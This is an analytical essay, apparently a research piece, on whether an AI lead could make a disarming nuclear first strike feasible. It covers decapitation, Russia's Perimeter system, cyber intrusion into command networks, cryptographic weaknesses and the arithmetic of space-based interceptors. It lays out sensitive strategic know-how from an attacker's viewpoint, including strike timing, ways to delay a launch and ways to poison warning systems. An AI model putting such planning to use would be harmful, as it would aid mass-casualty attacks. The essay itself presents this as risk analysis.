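The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders before they could order a launch. Much of what is publicly known about the system comes from Bruce Blair, an American nuclear analyst who described it in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on it. A crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast launch orders directly to the missile forces.

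According to Yarynich, the crew could act only if the leadership had activated the system beforehand, the crew had lost contact with the leadership, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Perimeter exists and uses command rockets | strong, including a test in November 1984 and statements by Russian officers |
| It is still in service | the commander of Russia's missile forces said so in 2011 |
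| People make the final decision | testimony from former officers about the Soviet version |
| It can launch missiles with nobody involved | mostly rumour, often under the name "Dead Hand" |
| Russia has added modern AI to it | no public evidence |

Postol asserts that Russian forces would launch automatically under certain conditions, but he infers this from Russia's short warning time. An attacker would still have to take the possibility seriously, because it could not safely test whether he is right.

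### What AI could add to the attack

The methods that would help an attacker track mobile launchers would also help it track mobile command posts, which are far fewer and reveal their positions whenever they transmit. The attacker could also use AI to follow leaders through hacked cameras, their guards' phones and the routines of their staff.

Command aircraft would still be hard to destroy in flight. After ten minutes at 900 km/h, an aircraft could be anywhere within 150 km of its starting point, an area of about 70,700 square km. If each warhead could bring down an aircraft within 5 km of the explosion, covering that area would take about 900 warheads. The attacker would instead need to track the aircraft continuously and have a fighter or missile nearby, or destroy it before it took off.

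AI might be more useful for choosing the moment to attack. An attacker might want the rival's leader away from any bunker, the command aircraft on the ground, most of the submarines in port and the mobile launchers in garrison. If each condition holds a fifth of the time, independently of the others, all four hold together for about 14 hours a year. AI could recognise such a moment and time the strike for it. But the attacker's forces would have to be ready whenever such a moment came, without alarming the rival.

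A short delay could matter a great deal against silos. If a defender needs 13 minutes to launch and warheads arrive after 14, its missiles escape. A two-minute delay would leave them in their silos when the warheads hit. A false report, a jammed link, an intrusion into command networks or an argument over whether the attack is real might cause such a delay. The delay would have to be much longer to help the attacker find more submarines and mobile launchers, as Winter-Levy suggests it could. Finding them could take hours or days, and the crews would spend that time hiding.

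The attacker would have to block every way of sending an order for as long as weapons survived. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each made up of a person with authority to order a launch and a working link to the forces, and the attacker has a 95% chance of blocking each. An order would still have about a 40% chance of getting through. The attacker would do better if the routes shared a weakness, such as needing codes that only a few people hold.

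Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 shows that killing a country's military leaders can delay its retaliation. Israel's opening strikes killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, the head of the Revolutionary Guards and the commander of its missile force. Iran launched drones within hours but did not fire its first large salvo of ballistic missiles until that evening. It fired hundreds over 12 days. A delay of most of a day would be very valuable in a disarming strike, but Iran had no nuclear weapons and presumably no launch orders prepared for the loss of its leaders.

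### How partial success could bring retaliation

An incomplete attack on a rival's command system may cause the launch it was meant to prevent. Chambers and colleagues point out that a president who expected to be killed, or to lose contact with his forces, might feel pressure to order a strike while he still could. Losing warning satellites could have the same effect, because leaders would probably take it as the start of a larger attack.

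Arrangements such as Perimeter and the letters of last resort make cutting off command riskier for the attacker. Losing contact with the government is one of the conditions for activating them, so a more thorough attack on communications is more likely to set them off. Killing the leaders would also remove the people who could agree to a ceasefire or order the surviving crews not to fire.

Like Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers, two other recent attacks on warning systems or nuclear infrastructure did not lead to nuclear use. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, says India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia would have much more reason to see a damaged radar as the start of a nuclear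 attack if the country responsible had hundreds of warheads minutes away.

The danger of early launch also depends on what leaders believe about the attacker's AI. A *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers fear American AI could help find and strike China's missiles (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). A government with that fear has more reason to launch on warning, and may do so in response to a false alarm.

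### AI in the defender's own warning system

AI could give the defender some time back. It could combine satellite and radar data faster than people can and help distinguish missiles from space debris or sunlight on clouds. Hays thinks clearer warning would allow a longer conference with more advisers. AI could also help commanders work out which forces had survived, so that leaders felt less need to launch early.

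The same systems could weaken the safeguard of requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, which helps because a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. Richter and Tom worry that Chinese researchers want AI to merge the data into a single verdict, and that officers might then accept it without checking each sensor. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, whereas American analysts worried more about false alarms.

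False alarms have been frequent enough to make this a serious concern. In 1979 someone loaded a training scenario into the American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused false warnings of a Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false partly because a real attack would have been much larger. An AI might well make the same judgement, but if it reported an attack with high confidence, the next officer might be less willing to overrule it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls this tendency automation bias and expects it to be strongest under time pressure.

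An attacker with better AI could exploit that trust. Shanahan imagines faked video of political or military leaders, and Hays mentions poisoned training data. Either might persuade the defender's officers that a real attack was a false alarm, though a small mistake could convince them that the attack was real. Superhuman AI might predict their reaction better than any human planner, but it would have few real nuclear crises to learn from.

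## Cyberattack and cyberdefence between unequal AI powers

An attacker would usually have to break into computers to delay a launch order or fake a warning. An AI lead should help more directly here than against submarines or silos, because the weapon is software. The attacker needs no new factories and can test many ideas in minutes. Pimpale thinks cyberattack is where AI could do most to stop a rival from launching on warning, but also where success would be hardest to guarantee.

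An attacker might hope to control a rival's systems for years, reading its messages and switching systems off at will. A disarming strike would require control for much less time, but the attacker would need to be more certain of it, because the attack would have to work on a few well-protected systems at one particular moment.

### What an attack needs

| Requirement | What it means | What AI could add |
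|---|---|---|
| A flaw | an error that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend | a great deal, since AI already finds flaws in bulk |
| Access | a way to reach the system that has the flaw | less if the system is isolated and the attacker needs an insider or a supplier |
| Persistence | staying inside through updates, repairs and inspections | better concealment, though the defender's AI will be looking |
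| Knowledge of the target | how the equipment works and how its operators react | a lot, if the attacker can steal the documents |
| Timing | an effect that starts at the right moment and lasts long enough | little, if the attacker cannot contact the system |

If an attacker has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the five requirements for a single system, it has about a 33% chance of meeting all five. At 95% each, the chance rises to 77%.

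### Stuxnet and later attacks

Stuxnet, the best-documented cyberattack on physical equipment, took years to prepare. The malicious software damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has formally admitted responsibility. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the software travelled on USB drives, probably through Iranian contractors. It exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows. When it reached the right equipment, it changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators recordings of normal readings.

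The security company Symantec later traced an early version of Stuxnet to 2005. The attackers reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's, some of them from Libya's abandoned nuclear programme. Inspectors' records suggest that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. The software also spread far beyond the Natanz enrichment plant, and a Belarusian security company discovered it in June 2010.

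Pimpale cites Stuxnet as evidence that isolating a computer does not make it safe. But Stuxnet broke only about one centrifuge in nine, and it took months, during which nobody was trying to fire a weapon.

Two later attacks came closer to what a disarming strike would require. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, after at least six months inside the electricity companies' networks. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. In February 2022 Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems about an hour before it invaded Ukraine, but Ukraine's army had other ways to communicate and kept fighting.

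AI could have done much of the research behind these attacks faster, but it is less clear whether AI could have shortened the wait for a contractor to carry a USB drive into Natanz.

### The flood of software flaws in 2026

AI has already made software flaws much easier to find. More than 100,000 new flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026). The security company VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of them with help from AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). It fixed another 1,093 in November, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

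According to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws, and that share is steady. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's finding that exploitation has grown by almost 100%. The two findings are compatible, because if the share stays at 1.4% while the total doubles from about 48,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from roughly 670 to 1,400.

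Fixing flaws is harder to speed up. In Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gives outside organisations access to its models so they can find flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count from the project's public ledger.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Flaws Anthropic says the project has found | 37,966 |
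| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

So only about 4% of the 5,276 flaws were marked as fixed. The true share is probably higher, because companies such as Microsoft fix flaws in their own products without listing them in the ledger, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Some reports were also wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

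People cause much of the delay. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's staff had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws. AI can also write repairs, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models, since overtaken by newer ones, to repair six serious flaws. Few of the repairs blocked every known line of attack without changing how the software behaved.

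OpenAI says its Astra model has reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, so it is initially limiting the strongest capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI defined that threshold partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

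### Weaknesses in cryptography

A state that could secretly break modern encryption would have something like Ultra on a far larger scale. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, users will have to move to different methods. The companies told the US government and are not publishing how they found the weaknesses.

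They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who urged organisations to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. These are the main older methods that let computers exchange secrets without already sharing a key.

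Switching to quantum-resistant encryption everywhere will take years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, while US federal agencies have until 2030. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. Old messages might contain tunnel plans, crew routines or the names of people who could be bribed, though they would not show a launcher's current location.

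The replacements may also have weaknesses. Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards but found no practical way to break them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, another signature method meant to withstand quantum computers.

Launch orders are probably less exposed than ordinary traffic because they are short and the sender and receiver can share secret codes in advance. The sender and receiver could use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. No amount of intelligence or computing power can break a properly used one-time pad, so the attacker would have to steal it or tamper with the equipment at either end.

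### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose the attacker knows of 10 or 100 usable flaws in a system, and the defender has a fixed chance of finding and repairing each one in time.

| Defender's chance of fixing each flaw | Chance that one of 10 remains | Chance that one of 100 remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | practically certain |
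| 90% | 65% | practically certain |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

Most governments also depend on old software that nobody maintains. Even a patch can be dangerous, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Krebs on Security reports that this year's huge batches of patches are straining corporate security teams, who often have to test each patch before installing it.

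But the defender owns the code, so it can have AI search new software for flaws before anyone uses it, rewrite old programs, disconnect machines and watch for intruders. One repair can protect every copy of a program, forcing the attacker to find another flaw. In an August 2026 letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and others described the present as a "defenders' window" for fixing weaknesses that have accumulated over years (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)).

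Defenders can also require an attacker to get through several different barriers. If there are three and the attacker knows of 10 flaws in each, a defender who fixes 99% of flaws leaves the attacker about a one in 1,100 chance of getting through all three. If the defender fixes only 90%, the chance is 28%.

In the long run, mathematical proof may be the best defence. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI that can prove famous theorems should greatly reduce that labour. A correct proof holds against an attacker of any intelligence, but it does not cover mistakes in the specification, faults in the hardware or people who can be tricked.

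### How the size of the lead changes the answer

An attacker with a lead of a few months would find some flaws that the defender's AI missed. Anthropic reports that AI models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. At that average pace, a country seven months behind, as Pimpale estimates China is, would score about 20 points lower. In the example of the three barriers, a fall in the defender's success from 99% to 90% was enough to make a hopeless attack plausible.

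An attacker can easily waste a short lead, however. If it takes months to get inside the defender's systems and the defender installs repairs within days, the best flaws the attacker has found may be fixed before it can use them. But if the defender takes months to install repairs, the attacker may succeed even with worse AI.

An attacker with a lead of several years might exploit kinds of flaw that the defender's AI could not recognise. The defender might also be unable to tell whether it had removed an intruder. The attacker could then plausibly gain lasting access to much of the defender's civilian internet, telephone system and industry. Russia, whose AI is further behind, would be more exposed than China.

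An attacker would find it harder to keep control of the most important systems. Each visible use of that control would reveal it, and the rival could respond by replacing machines, returning to simpler equipment or delivering messages by hand. Doing this everywhere would be expensive and would slow the rival's economy and armed forces, but a state can afford it for the small number of systems that carry nuclear orders.

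### Getting into nuclear command networks

Many nuclear command systems have no connection to the internet, and some are very old. One American system for sending nuclear messages used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Pimpale thinks the software in such old equipment almost certainly contains flaws, and nobody may be left who understands it well enough to repair it. But an attacker has to learn unusual machines from scarce documents, and because the systems differ, a flaw in one may not exist in the next. Modernisation will probably make these systems easier to repair, but it will also give attackers more software and more connections to target.

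Access to an isolated system may depend on people. Pimpale suggests that AI could identify contractors' disgruntled former employees, whom a spy might recruit. It could also look for a supplier whose parts end up in the target's equipment.

An attacker could not rehearse on the real system. The makers of Stuxnet could test it because they had the same centrifuges as Iran and could buy the same controllers, but no one can buy a copy of Russia's launch network. Superhuman AI might build a good simulation from stolen documents, but the simulation would not include a part that a technician had replaced last month or show what an officer would do when a screen went blank. The attacker also might not be able to tell whether its hidden software was still in place, because software on an isolated machine cannot easily send information out.

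The longer an attacker stays in a system, the more likely the defender is to discover the intrusion. Suppose an attacker has entered ten command systems, and the defender has a 2% chance each month of discovering each intrusion. The chance that the defender has found none of them is about 55% after three months and about one in 1,400 after three years. An AI lead would therefore help most if it let the attacker get into every system shortly before the strike.

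The main danger to the attacker would be discovery. The same access can be used for spying or sabotage, so the defender's leaders could not be sure which the intruder intended. Pimpale warns that they might raise their alert level, sending submarines to sea and launchers into forests. Russia's leaders might also conclude that someone was trying to disrupt their nuclear response, which Russian doctrine lists as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons.

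American officials have faced a milder version of this problem. In 2024 they announced that Chinese hackers had spent at least five years inside the networks of some American infrastructure operators, apparently preparing to disrupt their services in a war. The United States removed some of the malicious software and publicly accused China, but did not treat the intrusion as the start of an attack. These were civilian networks, though, and discovering a similar intrusion in nuclear command systems during a crisis could be much more dangerous.

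Spying may be more useful than sabotage. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might be able to hack the systems a state uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. If those systems recorded patrol areas, the attacker could search a much smaller part of the ocean. Stolen orders sending mobile launchers to particular forests would narrow the search for them in the same way. A navy can reduce this risk by letting captains choose their own routes and keeping no record of them on shore.

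### Whether delay or doubt would be enough

Pimpale thinks an attacker could keep missiles in their silos by delaying any step before launch, without having to control the command network. He considers even a delay of 15 to 30 minutes strategically significant.

An attacker could cause some of that delay by creating doubt. If warning computers had been failing for weeks, officers might dismiss a real alert as another fault. Pimpale suggests striking during a solar flare, when defenders expect interference, and notes that solar activity should peak again around 2035. A flare would also disrupt the attacker's missile defences. With three major nuclear powers, leaders might also hesitate because they were unsure which of the other two had attacked. Pimpale expects such methods to gain a few minutes but probably not to prevent retaliation. In a crisis they could backfire, because officers might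 take several failures at once as the first sign of an attack.

In October 2010, crews in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes, apparently because of a badly fitted circuit card. The US Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft. To prevent a launch, a cyberattack would therefore have to disrupt both the normal links and the airborne backup for all 400 American ICBMs.

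If Pimpale is right, a cyberattack is considerably more likely to be useful, because delaying a launch is much easier than taking control. But the attacker would still need to rely on the cyberattack working. If the cyberattack had a 90% chance of delaying Russia's launch for long enough, there would be a one in ten chance that up to 126 missiles had left their silos.

Even a reliable delay would mainly help against silos, because the crews of submarines and dispersed launchers could still fire if their orders came an hour late. Against the United States, a delay might help an attacker destroy the 400 warheads in silos but not the larger number at sea. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage in peacetime, so an attacker might hardly need the delay then. Pimpale treats slowing the launch as necessary but not sufficient.

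## Intercepting the missiles that survive

Even a defence that stopped 99% of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads would let about 18 through. After a largely successful disarming strike, the same defence might have to stop only a few dozen warheads.

### Three chances to intercept

| Phase of flight | Length | What helps the defence | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3 to 5 minutes for most missiles | the exhaust is bright and the warheads are still on the missile | the interceptor has to be close to the launch site |
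| Midcourse, in space | about 20 minutes | one base can protect a very large area | decoys |
| Terminal, back in the air | under 30 seconds | air slows light decoys | each battery protects only a small area |

Decoys work in space because, with no air to slow them, a metal-coated balloon and a heavy warhead released at the same speed follow the same path. The missile's designers can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that all the objects look identical to radar, and heat the empty balloons to the same temperature as the one with the warhead. When the group re-enters the atmosphere, the balloons fall behind, but by then the warhead is seconds from its target.

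The current American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small guided craft that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. Pimpale puts its chance of success at 55%, close to its record in tests. The tests were easier than a war would be, since the crews knew roughly when to expect the target, and the military did not try to hit a target of intercontinental range until 2017.

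Firing four interceptors at each warhead would raise the chance of a hit to about 96% if the misses were independent, but 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads, and a Russian Borei-class submarine carries 64. The misses may not be independent, because a decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool the next three. Russia's defence protects only Moscow and China has no known nationwide defence, so China would have even more to build if it were the attacker.

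Pimpale thinks AI could cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, and that each could carry tens of small kill vehicles. He considers it highly likely that such a defence could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. At four kill vehicles per warhead and ten per interceptor, that would take 128 interceptors, which would cost about $3 billion including a $21 million silo for each. If every warhead travelled with nine convincing decoys, the defence would need ten times as many interceptors, at a cost of about $31 billion. The United States could still afford that, but the rival could probably add decoys for less than it costs to add kill vehicles, because balloon decoys are light and cheap.

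AI could help sort warheads from decoys by comparing how they wobble, cool and reflect radar. If the decoys were good enough, though, sensors would detect no difference. Pimpale suggests using lasers to create one. A laser pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, and the recoil would push a decoy balloon off course but hardly move a warhead. Lockheed Martin built a 300-kilowatt solid-state laser in 2023, but nobody has put a laser of this kind in orbit.

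### Why so many interceptors have to orbit

A boost-phase defence can hit the missile before it releases any decoys. Many Russian and Chinese silos are too far inland for interceptors on ships or foreign bases to reach a missile in time, so the interceptors have to be in space. To be close enough, they have to orbit at a height of 300 to 500 km, where a satellite cannot stay over one place. Most of them will therefore be out of reach when a missile is launched. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for each one within reach.

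An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by its available flight time, which is the missile's burn time minus the release time. The release time is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's departure. An interceptor with a reach of *r* km covers a circle of π*r*² square km. Dividing the Earth's surface area, 4π × 6,378² square km, by the area of that circle gives the absentee ratio, 4 × (6,378/*r*)². The examples here assume interceptors fly at 6 km a second.

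| Missile's burn time | Release time | Reach | Interceptors in orbit for each one in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 seconds | 45 seconds | about 850 km | about 230 |
| 186 seconds | 15 seconds | about 1,030 km | about 155 |
| 100 seconds | 45 seconds | 330 km | about 1,500 |
| 100 seconds | 15 seconds | 510 km | about 630 |

Russia's Topol, an older mobile missile, burns for 186 seconds. If AI cut the release time from 45 seconds to 15, the defence would need about a third fewer interceptors. But if the rival switched to missiles that burned for 100 seconds, the defence would need nearly three times the original number, even with the faster release.

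Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, use a fuller model, which they adapted from one that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. It amounts to this formula:

interceptors = *M* × 4 × sin(*L*) × (6,378 / (*v* × (*b* + *d* − *t*) + *A*))²

*M* is the number of missiles launched together, and *L* is the northernmost latitude that the defence has to cover. Satellites can stay between that latitude and its southern equivalent, which reduces the area they have to be spread over. The interceptor's speed is *v*, the missile's burn time is *b* and the release time is *t*. Any extra time after the engines stop in which a hit would still be useful is *d*, and the radius of the launch area is *A*. The formula puts one interceptor within reach of each missile, with no spares.

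The results below are for interceptors that fly at 4 km a second, the speed Lair and colleagues consider most feasible.

| Target | Missiles | Burn time | 45-second release | 30-second release | 15-second release | Initial cost with 30-second release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean mobile missile base | 4 | 100 seconds (hypothetical) | 9,141 | 5,646 | 3,830 | $24 billion |
| China's silo field at Hami | 110 | 190 seconds | 33,007 | 27,319 | 22,985 | $118 billion |
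| Russian silo field for the new Sarmat missile | 34 | 245 seconds, plus 100 | 2,906 | 2,646 | 2,420 | $11 billion |

The model requires only 2,646 interceptors against Sarmat partly because it allows another 100 seconds for interception after the engines stop, when the missile may already have released most of its warheads. Without that allowance, the formula gives about 5,500. Even if an interceptor hits the missile during the boost phase, the warheads may survive and fall short of their targets, possibly on a third country.

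Faster interceptors reach farther, so fewer are needed, but they require much heavier rockets. At 8 km a second, about 7,100 interceptors could cover the Hami field with a 30-second release. Each satellite would weigh 5.4 tonnes instead of 0.7, and the constellation would cost $171 billion instead of $118 billion.

The American Physical Society estimated in a 2025 study of missile defence that attempting to stop ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors. It expected American defences to remain unreliable for the next 15 years, even against a small attack.

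### What a 15-second release requires

A 2003 study by the same society found that satellites may not detect a missile through cloud until it is 7 km up, a height that a solid-fuel missile reaches in about 30 seconds. The study allowed another 15 seconds to work out where the missile was going. AI could eliminate most of those 15 seconds, but releasing an interceptor 15 seconds after the missile's launch in cloudy weather would also require sensors that could detect the launch through cloud.

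It would also leave no time for a human decision. Lair and colleagues warn that such a system might shoot at a peaceful space launch. That is a strong objection to running it in peacetime, but a government starting a nuclear war would probably accept the risk, and could switch to automatic release shortly before its attack.

### Golden Dome and its two price tags

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence of the whole United States against missiles from any country, a project now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system to match the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion.

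The two figures measure different things. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026) quotes David Mosher, who runs the budget office's national security analysis, as saying that his staff priced the system described in the executive order, not the one the Pentagon is building, which he knew nothing about. The Pentagon's figure covers ten years instead of 20, and it may leave out equipment the armed services will buy from their own budgets. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says the budget office priced "legacy capabilities" that his design does not rely on, according to TribLive. But Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator who supports the project, expects it to cost trillions if the Pentagon builds it to the president's vision.

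Interceptors in orbit account for most of the gap. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the budget office assumed a constellation of 7,800, at an average of $22 million each. Because air resistance would bring each one down after about five years, the United States would have to buy about 30,000 over two decades. The constellation would provide two shots at each of ten missiles launched together, so only 20 of the 7,800 interceptors, or one in 390, would be within reach.

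Without boost-phase interceptors, the budget office's estimate falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). That is about $22 billion a year, not far above the Pentagon's $18.5 billion. Guetlein has told Congress that he will not put the interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that the budget office had to guess the number and type of interceptors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst, independently reached a similar total. He calculated that a system able to stop five missiles in the boost phase, along with some other threats, would cost roughly $1 trillion over 20 years (Washington Technology, *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds*, 2026).

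The Pentagon's goals are now more modest than the order's. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due in 2028, will combine existing equipment to stop a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. A second stage with newer technology is due by 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for orbital interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. The command system has passed several tests, though the Pentagon has released few details (DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026)).

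The budget office says that Russia or China could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system it examined with the missiles they have now. But if an attacker first destroyed 97% of Russia's 324 land-based ICBMs, about ten of them would be left.

### Whether AI could make 100,000 interceptors affordable

Pimpale estimates that AI could help a country put 100,000 interceptors into orbit for about $20 billion. He assumes that each interceptor weighs 1,000 kg, costs $100,000 to build, and costs another $100,000 to launch on a reusable rocket such as SpaceX's Starship, at $100 per kg.

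| Basis | Cost of each interceptor, including launch | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale, with AI | $0.2 million | $20 billion |
| Lair and colleagues, deliberately low | $4.3 million | $430 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office | $22 million | $2.2 trillion |

Cheaper launches explain only part of the difference. Older studies assumed launch would be about 40% of the cost, judging by the figures in Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). The budget office now assumes launch costs $500 per kg, which makes it less than 5% of the total. Even free launches would save little more, so nearly all further savings have to come from the interceptor itself.

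Pimpale's price for the interceptor looks much too low. He bases it on estimates for Brilliant Pebbles, an American project of the late 1980s that planned an interceptor of about 45 kg but never deployed one. But he takes the weight from newer work, in which the satellite is some 20 times heavier. Lair and colleagues also start from the Brilliant Pebbles price, $1.3 million in today's money, and say that nobody is likely to achieve it. The kill vehicle on the newer of America's present interceptors costs about $60 million, although the Pentagon buys very few of them.

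His broader conclusion doesn't depend on the $20 billion figure, however. If AI made the budget office's interceptors ten times cheaper, 100,000 would cost $220 billion, and replacing a fifth of them each year would cost another $44 billion annually, about 5% of American defence spending. The programme would be huge, but the United States could afford it.

Production could be a greater obstacle than money. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation today, has about 10,500 satellites after seven years of launches. Starship, carrying 100 tonnes a flight, would need about 1,000 flights to launch 100,000 interceptors and another 200 a year to replace them. Pimpale treats mass production as the main technical uncertainty, because it depends on practical factory knowledge that AI may not have. He allows three to five years for construction.

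Pimpale is probably right that an attacker with 100,000 interceptors could cope with one submarine that survived the first strike. Suppose the submarine fires 16 missiles from the Barents Sea, at 75° north, and each burns for 190 seconds. With an interceptor speed of 4 km a second and a 30-second release, the formula gives about 12,000 interceptors for two shots at each missile. If the missiles burned for 100 seconds, the attacker would need about 64,000. These figures are somewhat low because the model assumes that an interceptor reaches full speed at once, but they still support the conclusion.

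It would not be enough against an intact force of fast-burning missiles. If China's missiles at Hami burned for 100 seconds, taking one shot at each would require about 130,000 interceptors if they were released after 30 seconds, or about 91,000 if they were released after 15. Hami is one of three new missile fields.

### How missile design can defeat the interceptors

The physicist Richard Garwin calculated in 1990 that shortening a missile's burn to 100 seconds would make it only 5% heavier. According to Lair and colleagues, a report to an American government panel found that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 60 seconds with a payload loss of less than 20%. An interceptor released 30 seconds after such a missile's launch and flying at 4 km a second would travel only 120 km before the missile burned out, so about 11,300 interceptors would have to orbit for each one in range. AI cannot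 do much about this, because there is so little time left to save.

Russia has also tested giving each warhead its own small engine to steer it after the main engines stop. The warheads can then separate as soon as the main engines stop, so an interceptor that arrives just afterward hits one warhead instead of the vehicle carrying them all.

The rival could attack the interceptors too. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that small missiles launched from the ground could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles at about a fortieth of the cost. Some Russian mobile missile bases also have lasers that can dazzle satellites. But the attacker would try to destroy these weapons in its first strike, whereas a fast-burning engine protects any missile that survives. Switching to such engines could take longer than Pimpale's three to five years, though, because the rival would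 have to replace missiles it already has.

### Defence as the partner of a first strike

If 20 warheads survive a first strike and the defence has a 90% chance of stopping each one, two get through on average. The chance of stopping all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number getting through, of 20 | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
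| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% |

Boost-phase interception improves these odds because one hit can stop several warheads. If the 20 warheads are on five missiles and the defence has a 90% chance of stopping each in time, the chance of stopping all five is about 59%.

Several layers of defence would stop more warheads. Suppose the boost-phase and midcourse defences each stop 80% of the warheads that reach them, and the terminal defence stops half of the rest. Then 2% of warheads would get through all three, and the chance of stopping all 20 would be about 67%. As with the strike itself, the failures might not be independent, because all three layers could depend on the same tracking satellites or command software.

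The first strike would also make the remaining missiles easier to intercept. Surviving crews might fire a few at a time from scattered places, without the coordination needed to overwhelm the defence. The attacker could choose a day with clear skies, have its terminal batteries ready around its cities and concentrate its sensors on the areas where submarines might be. Pimpale therefore argues that missile defence makes the plan viable, but still considers defence against an intact arsenal implausible.

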